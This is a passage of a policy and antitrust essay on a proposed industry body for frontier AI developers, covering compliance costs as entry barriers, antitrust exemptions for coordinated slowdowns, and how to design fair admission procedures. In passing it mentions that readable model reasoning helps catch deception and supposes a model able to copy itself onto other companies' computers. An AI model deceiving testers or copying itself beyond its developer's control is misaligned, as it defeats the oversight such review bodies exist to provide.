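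Suppose incumbents can serve a customer for $10 a month and an entrant can do it for $12. The threat of entry keeps the incumbents' price at about $12, so they earn $2 per customer. A new testing rule adds $1 to the incumbents' cost and $5 to the entrant's. The entrant now needs $17 to break even. The incumbents' cost is now $11, so they earn more than before at any price above $13, provided they keep their customers. If they could charge just under $17, their profit per customer would rise to nearly $6.

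They could charge that much only if they did not undercut one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for the same customers, so much of the extra profit might disappear. That would make the strategy less attractive, but the entrant's costs would still be $5 higher.

An older example is *Pennington*, one of the two cases that Noerr-Pennington petitioning immunity is named after. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and large mine operators had agreed to impose a high wage on the whole industry. Oliver Williamson's *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968) explains how this could disadvantage small mines. The large mines used more machinery and less labour per ton, so the same wage increase raised their costs less.

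No one can use the theory to determine why a company supports a rule. A developer that fears biological weapons and one that wants to keep out competitors might propose the same test, and it would cost an entrant the same amount either way. Whoever designs the body should therefore examine what each requirement costs entrants and whether a cheaper one would catch the same dangerous models.

### The same compliance bill for two developers

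The simplest way for an industry body to raise entry barriers is to impose fixed costs. If meeting its requirements cost each developer $10 million a year for safety staff, security, lawyers and an outside auditor, a large developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on compliance, while a small one with $40 million would spend 25%.

Lower fees would be of limited help to small developers. In FINRA's survey of its members, the application fee made up only about a fifth of what a new applicant spent on a full review. If the same share applied here, waiving the fee would cut the small developer's cost from $10 million to $8 million, still 20% of its revenue. To save developers more, the body would have to reduce the work it requires of them, for example by asking for fewer documents or doing more of the testing itself.

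The real cost would differ between the two companies. A large developer might have to pay more to secure more data centers and test more models, but it could also reuse much of the work. A safety team that has prepared one model for review knows which records to keep for the next, and it can apply what it learned to several releases a year. A newcomer has to build that team before it has released anything.

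### What a delay costs

A delay can hurt a new developer more than the compliance work does. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a finished model falls about 1.2 points further behind the best score for each month it waits.

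Suppose an entrant finishes a model that scores 3 points above the best one on the market. Its competitors keep releasing models at the usual pace, and the entrant spends $15 million a month on staff and computers. The table compares a 30-day review with a 180-day review, the limit in FINRA's rules.

| Length of review | Ground lost | Position at release | Spending while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
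| 30 days | 1.2 points | 1.8 points ahead | About $15 million |
| 180 days | 6.9 points | 3.9 points behind | About $89 million |

The entrant would lose its lead after about 78 days. A one-month review would make its product somewhat less impressive by the time it launched, while a six-month review would leave it well behind its competitors, even if it had been the best model on the market when the review began.

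These figures assume that only the entrant waits. If every developer waited 30 days, their models would come out in the same order. The entrant would still have a month of expenses and nothing to sell, but it would not fall behind in capability.

The greater danger is that a company's first application takes longer to review than its tenth. The body's staff would not know the newcomer's engineers or records, and would probably ask more questions. If reviews took 30 days for incumbents and 180 for the newcomer, the newcomer would lose about 5.8 points because of the extra 150 days. This could happen even if the written rules were the same for both, so anyone judging such a body should compare the review times of first-time and repeat applicants.

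The calculation is rough in other ways. Progress comes in jumps, so a model might lose no ground for a month and then fall well behind in a day when a competitor releases a new one. A few points on the index may also matter little to customers who mainly want a cheap model or one that handles Portuguese contracts well. A developer serving those customers would lose fewer sales by waiting, though its bills would be just as high.

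Frequent revisions to the tests could make a long review worse for entrants. If the body changed its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggested, a six-month review would probably span two revisions, so an entrant might prepare for one set of tests and then have to pass another. A 30-day review would span one revision at most.

### Tests built around the incumbents' methods

Experts from the leading labs would probably help write the first tests, and they would design them for models like their own. The labs could therefore capture a standard without planning to.

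One possible example is the proposal in Hassabis's plan that models produce text people can read, so that testers can follow their reasoning. There is a good safety reason for this, because deception is easier to catch when a model reasons in plain English. But some developers might build models that reason largely in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. If the body required readable reasoning, such a model would fail however safely it behaved. If the body instead required developers to show that they could detect deception, a newcomer could try to prove that its own method worked.

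The choice of benchmarks also affects which companies face review. If the body defined a frontier model mainly by its scores in mathematics and programming, a specialist company with an excellent programming model might have to put it through a full biological weapons review, even though the model has almost no knowledge of biology. A general-purpose model with slightly lower programming scores and far more knowledge of biology might be exempt. The body could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each danger, so that developers faced only the tests relevant to their models' capabilities.

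### Showing an unreleased model to a competitor's organization

A review before release requires a developer to reveal to the industry body what its model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, even if the developer keeps the weights to itself. A competitor with that information could cut its prices the week before the launch or release its own model sooner.

The model's answers are also valuable because a competitor can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described distillation in connection with a Chinese model. A tester who passed on a large collection of answers could save a competitor months of work. The developer might never find out, because similar answers from the competitor's next model would be weak evidence of a leak.

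Incumbents would face the same risk from one another, which gives them a reason to support strict confidentiality. But they would have an advantage over the newcomer if most of the body's staff came from their companies and expected to return. Even without leaking a file, an employee might help a former employer just by remembering that a startup's model was unexpectedly good at designing computer chips.

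Fear of disclosure could keep some developers from taking part in review even if nothing leaked. While review was voluntary, a cautious startup might decline, and its customers might then suspect it was hiding something.

### When membership becomes a seal of quality

Hassabis expected the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige" and presented this as an attraction of the plan. The prestige could be useful, because developers might accept costly tests voluntarily if customers rewarded them for it. But it could also make a voluntary body compulsory in practice, as Radiant Burners alleged the gas association's seal was.

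A hospital that wants to buy an AI system usually cannot judge how safe it is, so its purchasing department may require the Authority's approval, and its insurer may insist on it. This could happen without a boycott agreement, because each buyer may decide separately that an approved model is the safer choice and that nobody will blame them for choosing it. A developer without approval would then lose customers but have no such agreement to challenge in court.

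An exemption for smaller models could make this worse. A small company's model might fall below the threshold because it cannot do anything very dangerous. If the body reviewed only frontier models, the company could not earn the seal. It could tell the hospital that its model was too weak to need testing, but even if true, that would do little to persuade the hospital to buy it.

### Evidence that compliance costs keep firms out

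Research on other industries shows that regulation can greatly reduce entry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to study the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper's model of demand and entry predicted that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

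These numbers probably overstate the effect an AI body would have. An app developer can be one person who earns almost nothing from the app, so even a small legal cost may make that person give up. Other changes to the Play Store in those years could also explain some of the drop. The study is more relevant to a small company that adapts someone else's AI model than to one that trains a frontier model.

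A cement plant is closer to a frontier developer in that it costs a great deal to build and competes with only a few others. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), Stephen Ryan examined how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected American cement makers. He used data on when companies opened, expanded and closed plants to estimate what each decision cost them. He found that the amendments had significantly raised the cost of opening a plant, and estimated that this cost consumers and producers between $810 million and $3.2 billion in total.

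Ryan also showed how easily a regulator could miss this loss. The usual method, adding up what existing plants spend to comply, would have left out the harm to consumers from weaker competition and counted the existing producers as losers when they had gained. An AI body that asked only its members what a new rule cost them could make the same mistake, because it would leave out the companies that the rule discouraged from starting.

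Legislatures passed both laws, so neither study involved a body run by incumbents. The studies support the claim that compliance costs reduce entry, but not the claim that incumbents would use an AI body to raise those costs. They also measured the laws' harm to competition, not their benefits. If an AI body prevented even one serious disaster, that benefit might outweigh the loss of products that companies would otherwise have built.

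### The critics and the replies to them

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and who could take part. Cohere competes with the labs he accused, so he has a commercial reason to oppose them, but companies like his would also have to follow the rules. Axios reported a similar worry among critics of the proposals, that the leading labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

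Other critics worry that the body would be too lenient. Kahn reported complaints that FINRA is soft on the large brokerages that help fund it, including a former enforcement chief's view that its fines are too low. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, with independent audits. A body could easily have both faults, being lenient with its members and strict with newcomers. Making the tests mandatory would answer part of Bengio's objection, but if the companies Gomez distrusts controlled the tests, it would also give them more power over their competitors.

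Supporters can reply that most startups would never have to deal with the body, because models below the frontier would be exempt. How well this exemption works depends on whether the threshold rises with the frontier. A fixed threshold would gradually cover companies far behind the leaders. For example, if the threshold stayed at today's best score, and the leaders and a developer two years behind them all improved by 14 points a year, that developer would cross the threshold in two years, while still 28 points behind the leaders.

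The Frontier Model Forum's own definition uses a moving comparison with models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. On the same trend, a developer more than about a year behind would fall outside that definition. This protects small companies much better, but it doesn't help the few entrants that incumbents have most reason to fear, because the exemption ends just as a developer begins to threaten the incumbents. Ending it there may be right for safety, since models become more dangerous as they become more capable.

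The second reply is that independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board. They could object to a biased test and publicize it, but their power to stop it would depend on how many seats they had. If they held three of eleven, the incumbents could always outvote them, whereas FINRA's by-laws give people from outside the industry a majority. The body would also need to define "independent". One person discussed as a scientific adviser to the Authority, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to 李. He may be an excellent adviser, but OpenAI's competitors could reasonably ask whether he should help decide on their models.

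Supporters can also point out that computing costs far more than compliance. If a new developer spends $1 billion on chips and electricity to train a frontier model, the $10 million compliance bill from the earlier example adds only 1%, which is unlikely to deter investors who can provide the billion. The reply is persuasive for this kind of entrant, and it suggests that the cost of computing will keep out far more companies than any safety body would.

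This argument is less persuasive about delay, because an expensive project loses more money for every month it waits. It also does not cover companies that reach the frontier cheaply. A small team might take an open-weight frontier model and spend $2 million training it to help engineers design bridges. If the body treated the result as a new frontier model, the $10 million bill would be five times what the team had spent. But if it treated every modified model as already approved, someone could remove a model's safeguards and release it without a review.

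## Whether an AI body should be exempt from antitrust law

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the leading AI developers to slow down together, though he thought antitrust law might hinder this. He wrote that the government would not have to join the developers' discussions, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his competitors Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

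On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributed a similar accusation to the administration (a moat protects a business from competitors). But a top US official quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* said enforcers needed to hear more about the safety collaborations before judging them.

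Congress was divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for these companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. None seems to have become law by early December.

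On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver would protect engineers at two labs who discuss a dangerous model, but not a promise to release the next model six months late.

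### Slowing down and keeping others out

The public argument was mostly about speed. But if Congress exempted "actions that an industry body takes to reduce the risks of frontier models", it would also exempt a decision to refuse a new developer's model, which is a very different power to give a group of competitors.

A lab loses something by waiting six months to release a model, although less if its competitors wait too, but it loses nothing by helping to reject a competitor's model and may gain customers. A slowdown also harms millions of users, some of whom have already sued, whereas a rejection mainly harms one company that may have little money and no product on sale.

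That company's right to sue is therefore especially important. Suppose an AI body wrongly refuses to certify a new developer's model, and the developer can prove it lost $30 million. If the refusal violates the Sherman Act, the developer can recover $90 million and ask for an order to end the exclusion. If a statute exempts the body's admission decisions, the developer can recover nothing under antitrust law, even if the incumbents discussed keeping it out in emails. It might never see those emails, because it would have no lawsuit in which to demand them.

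Implied immunity can also bar antitrust claims, but courts normally infer it only where an agency supervises the body. A brokerage that FINRA rejects can still ask the SEC to overturn the decision. An exemption that created no such appeal would leave a rejected AI developer with neither an agency appeal nor an antitrust claim.

It may be hard to exempt slowdowns alone, because a slowdown works poorly if outsiders keep going. Suppose the leading labs stop improving their models for six months. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the best score would normally rise by about 7 points in that time, so a developer 7 points behind could catch up by carrying on as usual. The labs would have both safety and commercial reasons to want that developer to stop too. They might ask cloud companies not to rent it computers, or have their industry body refuse to certify any model it trained during the pause.

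Either step would be a group boycott, and an exemption for "coordinated slowdowns" might well protect it. Congress could prevent this by exempting only the participants' promises about their own models and stating that the exemption does not cover anything they do to a company that has not joined.

### Is a joint slowdown illegal today?

Antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal per se. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examined how this rule would apply to a plan that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the plan, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on the model and other developers pause work on similar ones. They all resume only when adequate precautions are in place.

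The legal risk depends on what makes the other developers pause:

1. If they have promised nothing and respond only to public pressure, there is little risk, because they have made no agreement.
2. If they have signed a contract with one another to pause, the risk is considerable, and a court might well apply the per se rule.
3. If each has signed a separate contract with the same outside auditor, a court may still see an agreement, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. But Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a reasonable argument for the rule of reason.
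4. If a law or regulation requires them to pause, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The subscribers who sued will try to show that the four companies reached an agreement, and the companies will presumably say that each made its own decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Four executives who endorse the same proposal on the same day have done more than behave alike, but endorsing a proposal to cooperate is not a promise to delay a product. The subscribers' case would be much stronger if one lab had held back a model on condition that another did the same. They would also need to show what they lost, which is difficult when nobody knows what the labs would otherwise have released.

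The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. Petitioning immunity would probably protect those requests anyway.

Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because companies that want to maximize profit will choose the most profitable pace, which he expects to be much slower than the best one for society. He cites a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing, through their trade association, not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled. If the accusation was true, the agreement saved them money and left the air dirtier, so an agreement to innovate more slowly can also make people less safe. Hovenkamp allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change the courts' attitude, but a lab's lawyers could hardly rely on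 that in advance.

### Can safety justify a restraint?

The labs might instead admit to an agreement and argue that it protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge could not compare engineers' prices before choosing one. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do hasty, shoddy work, and that people might die as a result.

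Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, did not decide whether this was true. He held that the rule of reason asks how a restraint affects competition, and does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. An exception for dangerous goods and services, he wrote, "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes it is too dangerous for competition therefore has to persuade Congress to exempt it.

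The argument for a joint slowdown is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. The labs would say that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe, and that only an agreement can relieve that pressure. They could reply that a collapsing bridge kills dozens of people, while an AI disaster might kill millions. That is a powerful reason for Congress to act, but a court has little room to consider it under *Professional Engineers*, because the decision did not depend on how many people a bad engineer could kill.

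Safety can still help a defendant when it makes the market work better. If two AI systems go through the same test and the results are public, a hospital can compare them, and developers have a reason to compete on safety. A court could count this as a benefit to competition, as the Sixth Circuit did with the refrigerator standards in *Eliason*.

The same distinction applies to admission. If an AI body refuses a model because it helped testers design a pathogen, the body can argue that customers benefit from knowing that certified models do not do this. A court would then examine whether the test was fair and the rule reasonable. But if the body refuses a qualified developer because it fears that a sixth frontier developer would intensify the race, it is making the engineers' argument and should lose, even if that fear is sincere and well founded.

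One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to letting agencies or courts weigh lost competition against safety. The expert argued that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such weighing, and that allowing it would encourage other industries to justify restraints with whatever social goals were popular at the time. Others on the panel thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Both views may be right, since companies can often defend a shared test as good for competition but usually can't defend a shared delay that way.

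### What companies can do without an exemption

Several existing tools offer different amounts of protection and oversight, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic used some of that room in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. Felstead points out that they tested only publicly released models, and hopes clearer rules would encourage them to go further.

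A company unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The Department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. A favorable letter states only the Department's present intention, which can change, and does not bind anyone else. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

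The FTC offers something similar, called an advisory opinion. The Commission can withdraw an opinion that it issued itself, but it will not then act against a company for what the company did in good faith while relying on the opinion, provided the company disclosed all the relevant facts. An opinion from the FTC's staff gives less protection, because it does not bind the Commission. Neither kind stops an excluded developer from suing, though a judge may consider an agency's view that the plan is harmless.

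Until recently, companies could also consult general guidelines that the two agencies published in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to do harm. For example, joint research by competitors usually fell within a safety zone if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. In March 2026 a White House official said that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there were exactly five, joint research by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would leave only two others and fall outside the zone.

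The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of exemptions does not mean he opposes guidance. Felstead urged the agencies to write new guidelines that protect AI safety research. Several of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November 2026, so any replacement the agencies had issued by then had not settled the question for AI.

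### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies firmer protection. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their plans, anyone who sues over those plans can recover only actual damages. The developer that lost $30 million would recover that amount instead of $90 million. It could still get an injunction, but it might have to pay the defendants' legal costs if its claim was frivolous.

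Felstead believes the Act would cover labs that jointly design safety tests or exchange ways to measure a model's reliability. The Act probably would not cover a pause, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. He proposes an exception for pauses that follow specific safety findings, last a limited time, and result from a transparent, reviewable process.

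In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organizations that develop standards, including when they use those standards to certify products. An organization qualifies only if it works by consensus and its procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and provide due process and an appeal. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning would have trouble meeting these conditions if the three labs alone wrote its standards. The reduced damages could give them a reason to share control with smaller developers.

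The 2004 protection also covers only the organization, not the companies that take part in it. Under current law, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers might have limited its liability to Hydrolevel's actual losses if it had filed a notification that covered the work. The competitor that arranged the damaging letter would still have faced treble damages. This seems the right way to divide the risk, because it reduces what an organization pays for an honest mistake without protecting a company that uses the organization against a competitor.

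### An agreement under the Defense Production Act

Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government organize industry for national defense. The section lets the President arrange voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry out an approved agreement. In 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to prevent AI attacks on power grids might qualify.

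The government has much more control here than under a general exemption. It has to initiate the agreement, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The defense fails if a company acted in order to violate antitrust law. But if the approved agreement let the labs decide which models cloud companies could run, an excluded developer would have to prove that the labs had misused the agreement. An agreement limited to the participants' own models would avoid that problem.

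The table shows how much each tool would leave to a developer that an AI body had refused.

| Tool | What it protects | What an excluded developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, under the rule of reason | Standards and tests that do competition more good than harm | Sue for treble damages and an injunction |
| Justice Department business review letter | Nothing permanently, but it shows whether the Department now intends to sue | Bring the same suit, though the letter may influence the judge |
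| FTC advisory opinion | If the Commission issues it, good-faith reliance on it from FTC action | Bring the same suit, though the opinion may influence the judge |
| Notification under the 1993 Act and its 2004 extension | Research ventures and open, balanced standards bodies, from the per se rule and treble damages | Sue them for actual damages and an injunction, and sue companies that misused a standards body for treble damages |
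| Defense Production Act agreement | Actions that carry out an agreement the government has approved | Sue over actions outside the agreement, or over deliberate violations of antitrust law |
| New statutory exemption | Whatever conduct Congress lists | Nothing under antitrust law for that conduct, unless the statute preserves a right to sue |

### The arguments over a new exemption

The labs have a serious argument for some kind of exemption. A lab that pauses alone falls behind and may lose many of its customers. It would lose much less if the others promised to pause too, but section 1 of the Sherman Act makes such a promise legally risky. Because a violation can be a felony, even a small chance of prosecution may discourage an executive from calling a competitor. Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit, but that uncertainty alone can prevent it.

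In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their accusation is hard to prove or disprove. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that it wanted guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows, so it did not invent the concern for the 2026 debate. But even if the concern is real, Anthropic could still benefit from an overly broad exemption.

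Most members of the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption, and many of those wanted the agencies to provide guidance instead. One expected Congress to write an incoherent statute, and another pointed out that guidance is easier to change when new technology makes it outdated. At least one was willing to accept an exemption as an alternative to guidance, because explicit coordination without either would be a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not say which expert gave which answer.

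The Chamber had asked them about slowing the release of new capabilities, not about admitting competitors, but their answers suggest that they would be even less willing to exempt admission decisions. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", which applies more directly to a body that excludes competitors than to a pause.

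An exemption could be much narrower than the one they had in mind. Felstead supports the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. The draft is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies warn one another about attacks without violating antitrust law.

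The word "assistance" could be used against an entrant. If three incumbents tell a cloud company that a new developer's model is dangerous, and help the company remove the model from its computers, they could claim to be providing assistance to reduce a risk. The 2015 Act addresses this problem by stating that it does not permit boycotts, price fixing or the division of markets. An AI statute could repeat that list and add refusals of membership and certification.

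The Institute also suggests letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. This is a useful safeguard against a cartel that affects the whole country. It would help a small developer less, because the developer would have to persuade one of two busy agencies to take its case and would recover none of its losses even if the agency won.

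Congress could also avoid the issue by requiring the pause or by giving an agency the power to order one. The labs would then need no exemption, because they would be obeying the law, and no lab would have to trust its competitors to keep a promise. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of advance regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their own incentives were not enough. But in September Trump rejected calls for regulation. Unless Congress acts, labs that want a binding pause can safely agree on one only if the administration arranges it under the Defense Production Act.

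## Designing an admission procedure for new AI developers, with a worked example

Suppose Congress creates an industry body whose approval every frontier developer needs before releasing a model in the United States, and names a federal agency to supervise the body. Whoever writes the admission procedure must make eight main choices.

### 1. Admission by right or by discretion

If admission is by right, the body must admit any developer that meets its published standards, just as FINRA must admit any brokerage firm that meets its own. A refused developer knows which standard is in dispute, and an outside reviewer can check whether the developer met it. A body with discretion can refuse a developer because it "has concerns", and a reviewer then has no standard to check the refusal against.

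The case for discretion is that no one can list every danger in advance. A model might pass every published test and then, in the last week of review, turn out to be able to copy itself onto other companies' computers. Nguyen and colleagues also think the science of measuring AI models is too immature to support firm conclusions. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day. That could put a newcomer at a disadvantage, because it has no record of monitoring. The body could instead accept a written plan and check three months later whether the developer was following it.

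A reasonable compromise is admission by right with one exception. The body could refuse a developer over an unlisted danger if it described the danger in writing, told the agency at once, and proposed a general standard within 60 days. The standard would also apply to the members' own models, which should discourage them from inventing dangers.

Admission by right does little to help new developers if the standards are secret. The White House's testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An AI body can keep its test questions secret, but it should publish what each test measures and the pass mark.

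### 2. Who decides

Employees of member firms probably know the most about testing frontier models, but their employers benefit most when an applicant is refused. The decree against the Associated Press took away competitors' power over an applicant's admission, and an AI body should start from the same rule. Members could still comment on an application in writing, as long as the applicant could see and answer the comments.

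A panel of outside experts has less to gain. Designers often try to balance such panels with quotas. The American National Standards Institute, for example, has historically allowed no interest group more than a third of the seats on a body dealing with safety standards (ANSI, 2021). Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, doubts that quotas work. At ASTM International, a large standards organization, the voting committees met their quotas, but smaller working groups drawn largely from industry did much of the detailed work. Organizations also struggle to find consumer representatives with enough time and expertise. An AI body should therefore apply its conflict rules to the people who draft and score the tests as well as to those who vote.

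Leaving the decision to the agency would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but the agency would need far more capacity than the government has now. The Commerce Department's testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Commerce center had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

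Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, called for a new agency, preferably with five members, but thought Congress probably could not make it independent of the President. A President could promise not to dismiss its members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. An agency might therefore protect an entrant from most competitors but not from one with influence in the White House.

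Dividing the work seems safest. Full-time staff with no stake in any developer would decide applications, an outside panel would hear disputes, and the agency could overturn a decision by either.

### 3. Results or methods

A standard might require that a determined attacker get useful help with no more than 5% of dangerous requests. To make checking easier, the body can also name one safeguard it will always accept, while letting developers prove in other ways that they meet the limit.

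Results are harder to measure, though, and luck can decide a close case. Suppose testers send a model 200 dangerous requests, and it passes if it gives useful help with at most 10, or 5%. If each request is an independent trial, a model with a true rate of 4% will fail about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% will pass about 34% of the time. With 1,000 requests and a limit of 50, those errors fall to about 5% and 10%.

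A developer that narrowly fails should therefore get another test with fresh requests. But if the body allows three attempts and counts only the best, the 6% model has a 71% chance of passing. The body can prevent this by adding the results together, unless the developer has changed the model between tests.

### 4. A deadline, and what silence means

The procedure needs to set out what happens if the body misses its deadline. The law could treat the body's silence as provisional admission, a refusal, or a referral to the agency.

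Provisional admission puts the most pressure on the body, but it is dangerous if the body misses deadlines because it has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposal for mandatory testing by the Commerce Department's center. The center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the center's capacity. An incumbent could exploit such a rule by filing several applications at once and waiting for the deadline to pass.

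Treating the body's silence as a refusal keeps untested models off the market and gives the applicant a decision to appeal. It also lets the body shut out a competitor by doing nothing, and the applicant has no stated reasons to rebut in its appeal.

Under the third option, the file would go to the agency the day after the deadline, and the agency would have perhaps 14 days to admit the developer, refuse it or set conditions. This works only if the agency has staff who can understand the test results.

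The effect of silence should probably depend on which checks are unfinished. If the model has passed every danger test and staff are still checking paperwork, silence could count as provisional admission, with the developer keeping the weights private so that it can withdraw the model if staff later find a problem. If a danger test is unfinished, or the developer plans to publish the weights, the file should go to the agency.

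The time limit for a decision should run from the filing date, and staff should be able to pause it only once, while they wait for missing information. The body could also decide applications in the order it receives them. A member's next model would then have to wait for any newcomer's application filed earlier, which would give members a reason to pay for enough staff.

### 5. Fees scaled to size

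The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, gets part of its funding from fees that public companies pay based on their stock-market value. According to CFO Dive (2026), 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, an average of just under $5,000 each.

An AI body would have far fewer companies to charge, so the fee formula would matter more. Suppose it costs $60 million a year, and its members are four incumbents with $20 billion in revenue each and one entrant with $40 million. An equal split would charge each member $12 million. If fees were proportional to revenue, the entrant would pay about $30,000 and each incumbent about $15 million.

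Revenue is a poor basis for charging some newcomers, because a startup may have sold nothing and still have $2 billion from investors. The body might base the fee on spending on computers instead. A very low fee could also attract careless applications. The larger worry is that the four companies covering nearly all the body's costs will expect more influence, which is a reason to make the fee compulsory and keep those companies out of admission decisions.

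Lower fees don't reduce an applicant's other costs. Felstead notes that labs could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller labs. The body could similarly lend newcomers its testing tools.

### 6. Keeping an applicant's secrets

No board member who works for a competitor should see an application. The board can supervise the staff using summaries that don't identify the applicant, although with only a few developers in the market, members may guess who it is.

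The staff are a harder problem, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to develop its own evaluators through scholarships, stable careers and conflict rules, so that people don't take a job there just to move on to a lab. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year after they leave would protect applicants, but it would also make recruiting harder, and the body would probably have to pay them for that year.

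A body with access to every lab's unreleased models would also attract foreign spies. It could reduce both risks by testing a model on the developer's computers and keeping no copy of the weights. It should record who opens each file, and let the applicant object to a named evaluator who recently worked for a competitor.

### 7. Reasons, a hearing and outside review

Hospitals face a similar conflict when doctors judge the competence of a colleague who competes with them for patients. The U.S. *Health Care Quality Improvement Act* (1986) describes a hearing procedure that counts as adequate. The doctor gets written notice of the proposed action and the reasons, and at least 30 days to ask for a hearing. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides can hear the case, or the hospital can appoint people who are "not in direct economic competition" with the doctor. The doctor can bring a lawyer, question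 witnesses and get a written decision.

The Act also requires at least 30 days' notice of the hearing. That gives a doctor time to prepare a defence, but the delay could ruin a developer that is running out of money. The Act lets a doctor waive these conditions, and an AI developer should have the same choice.

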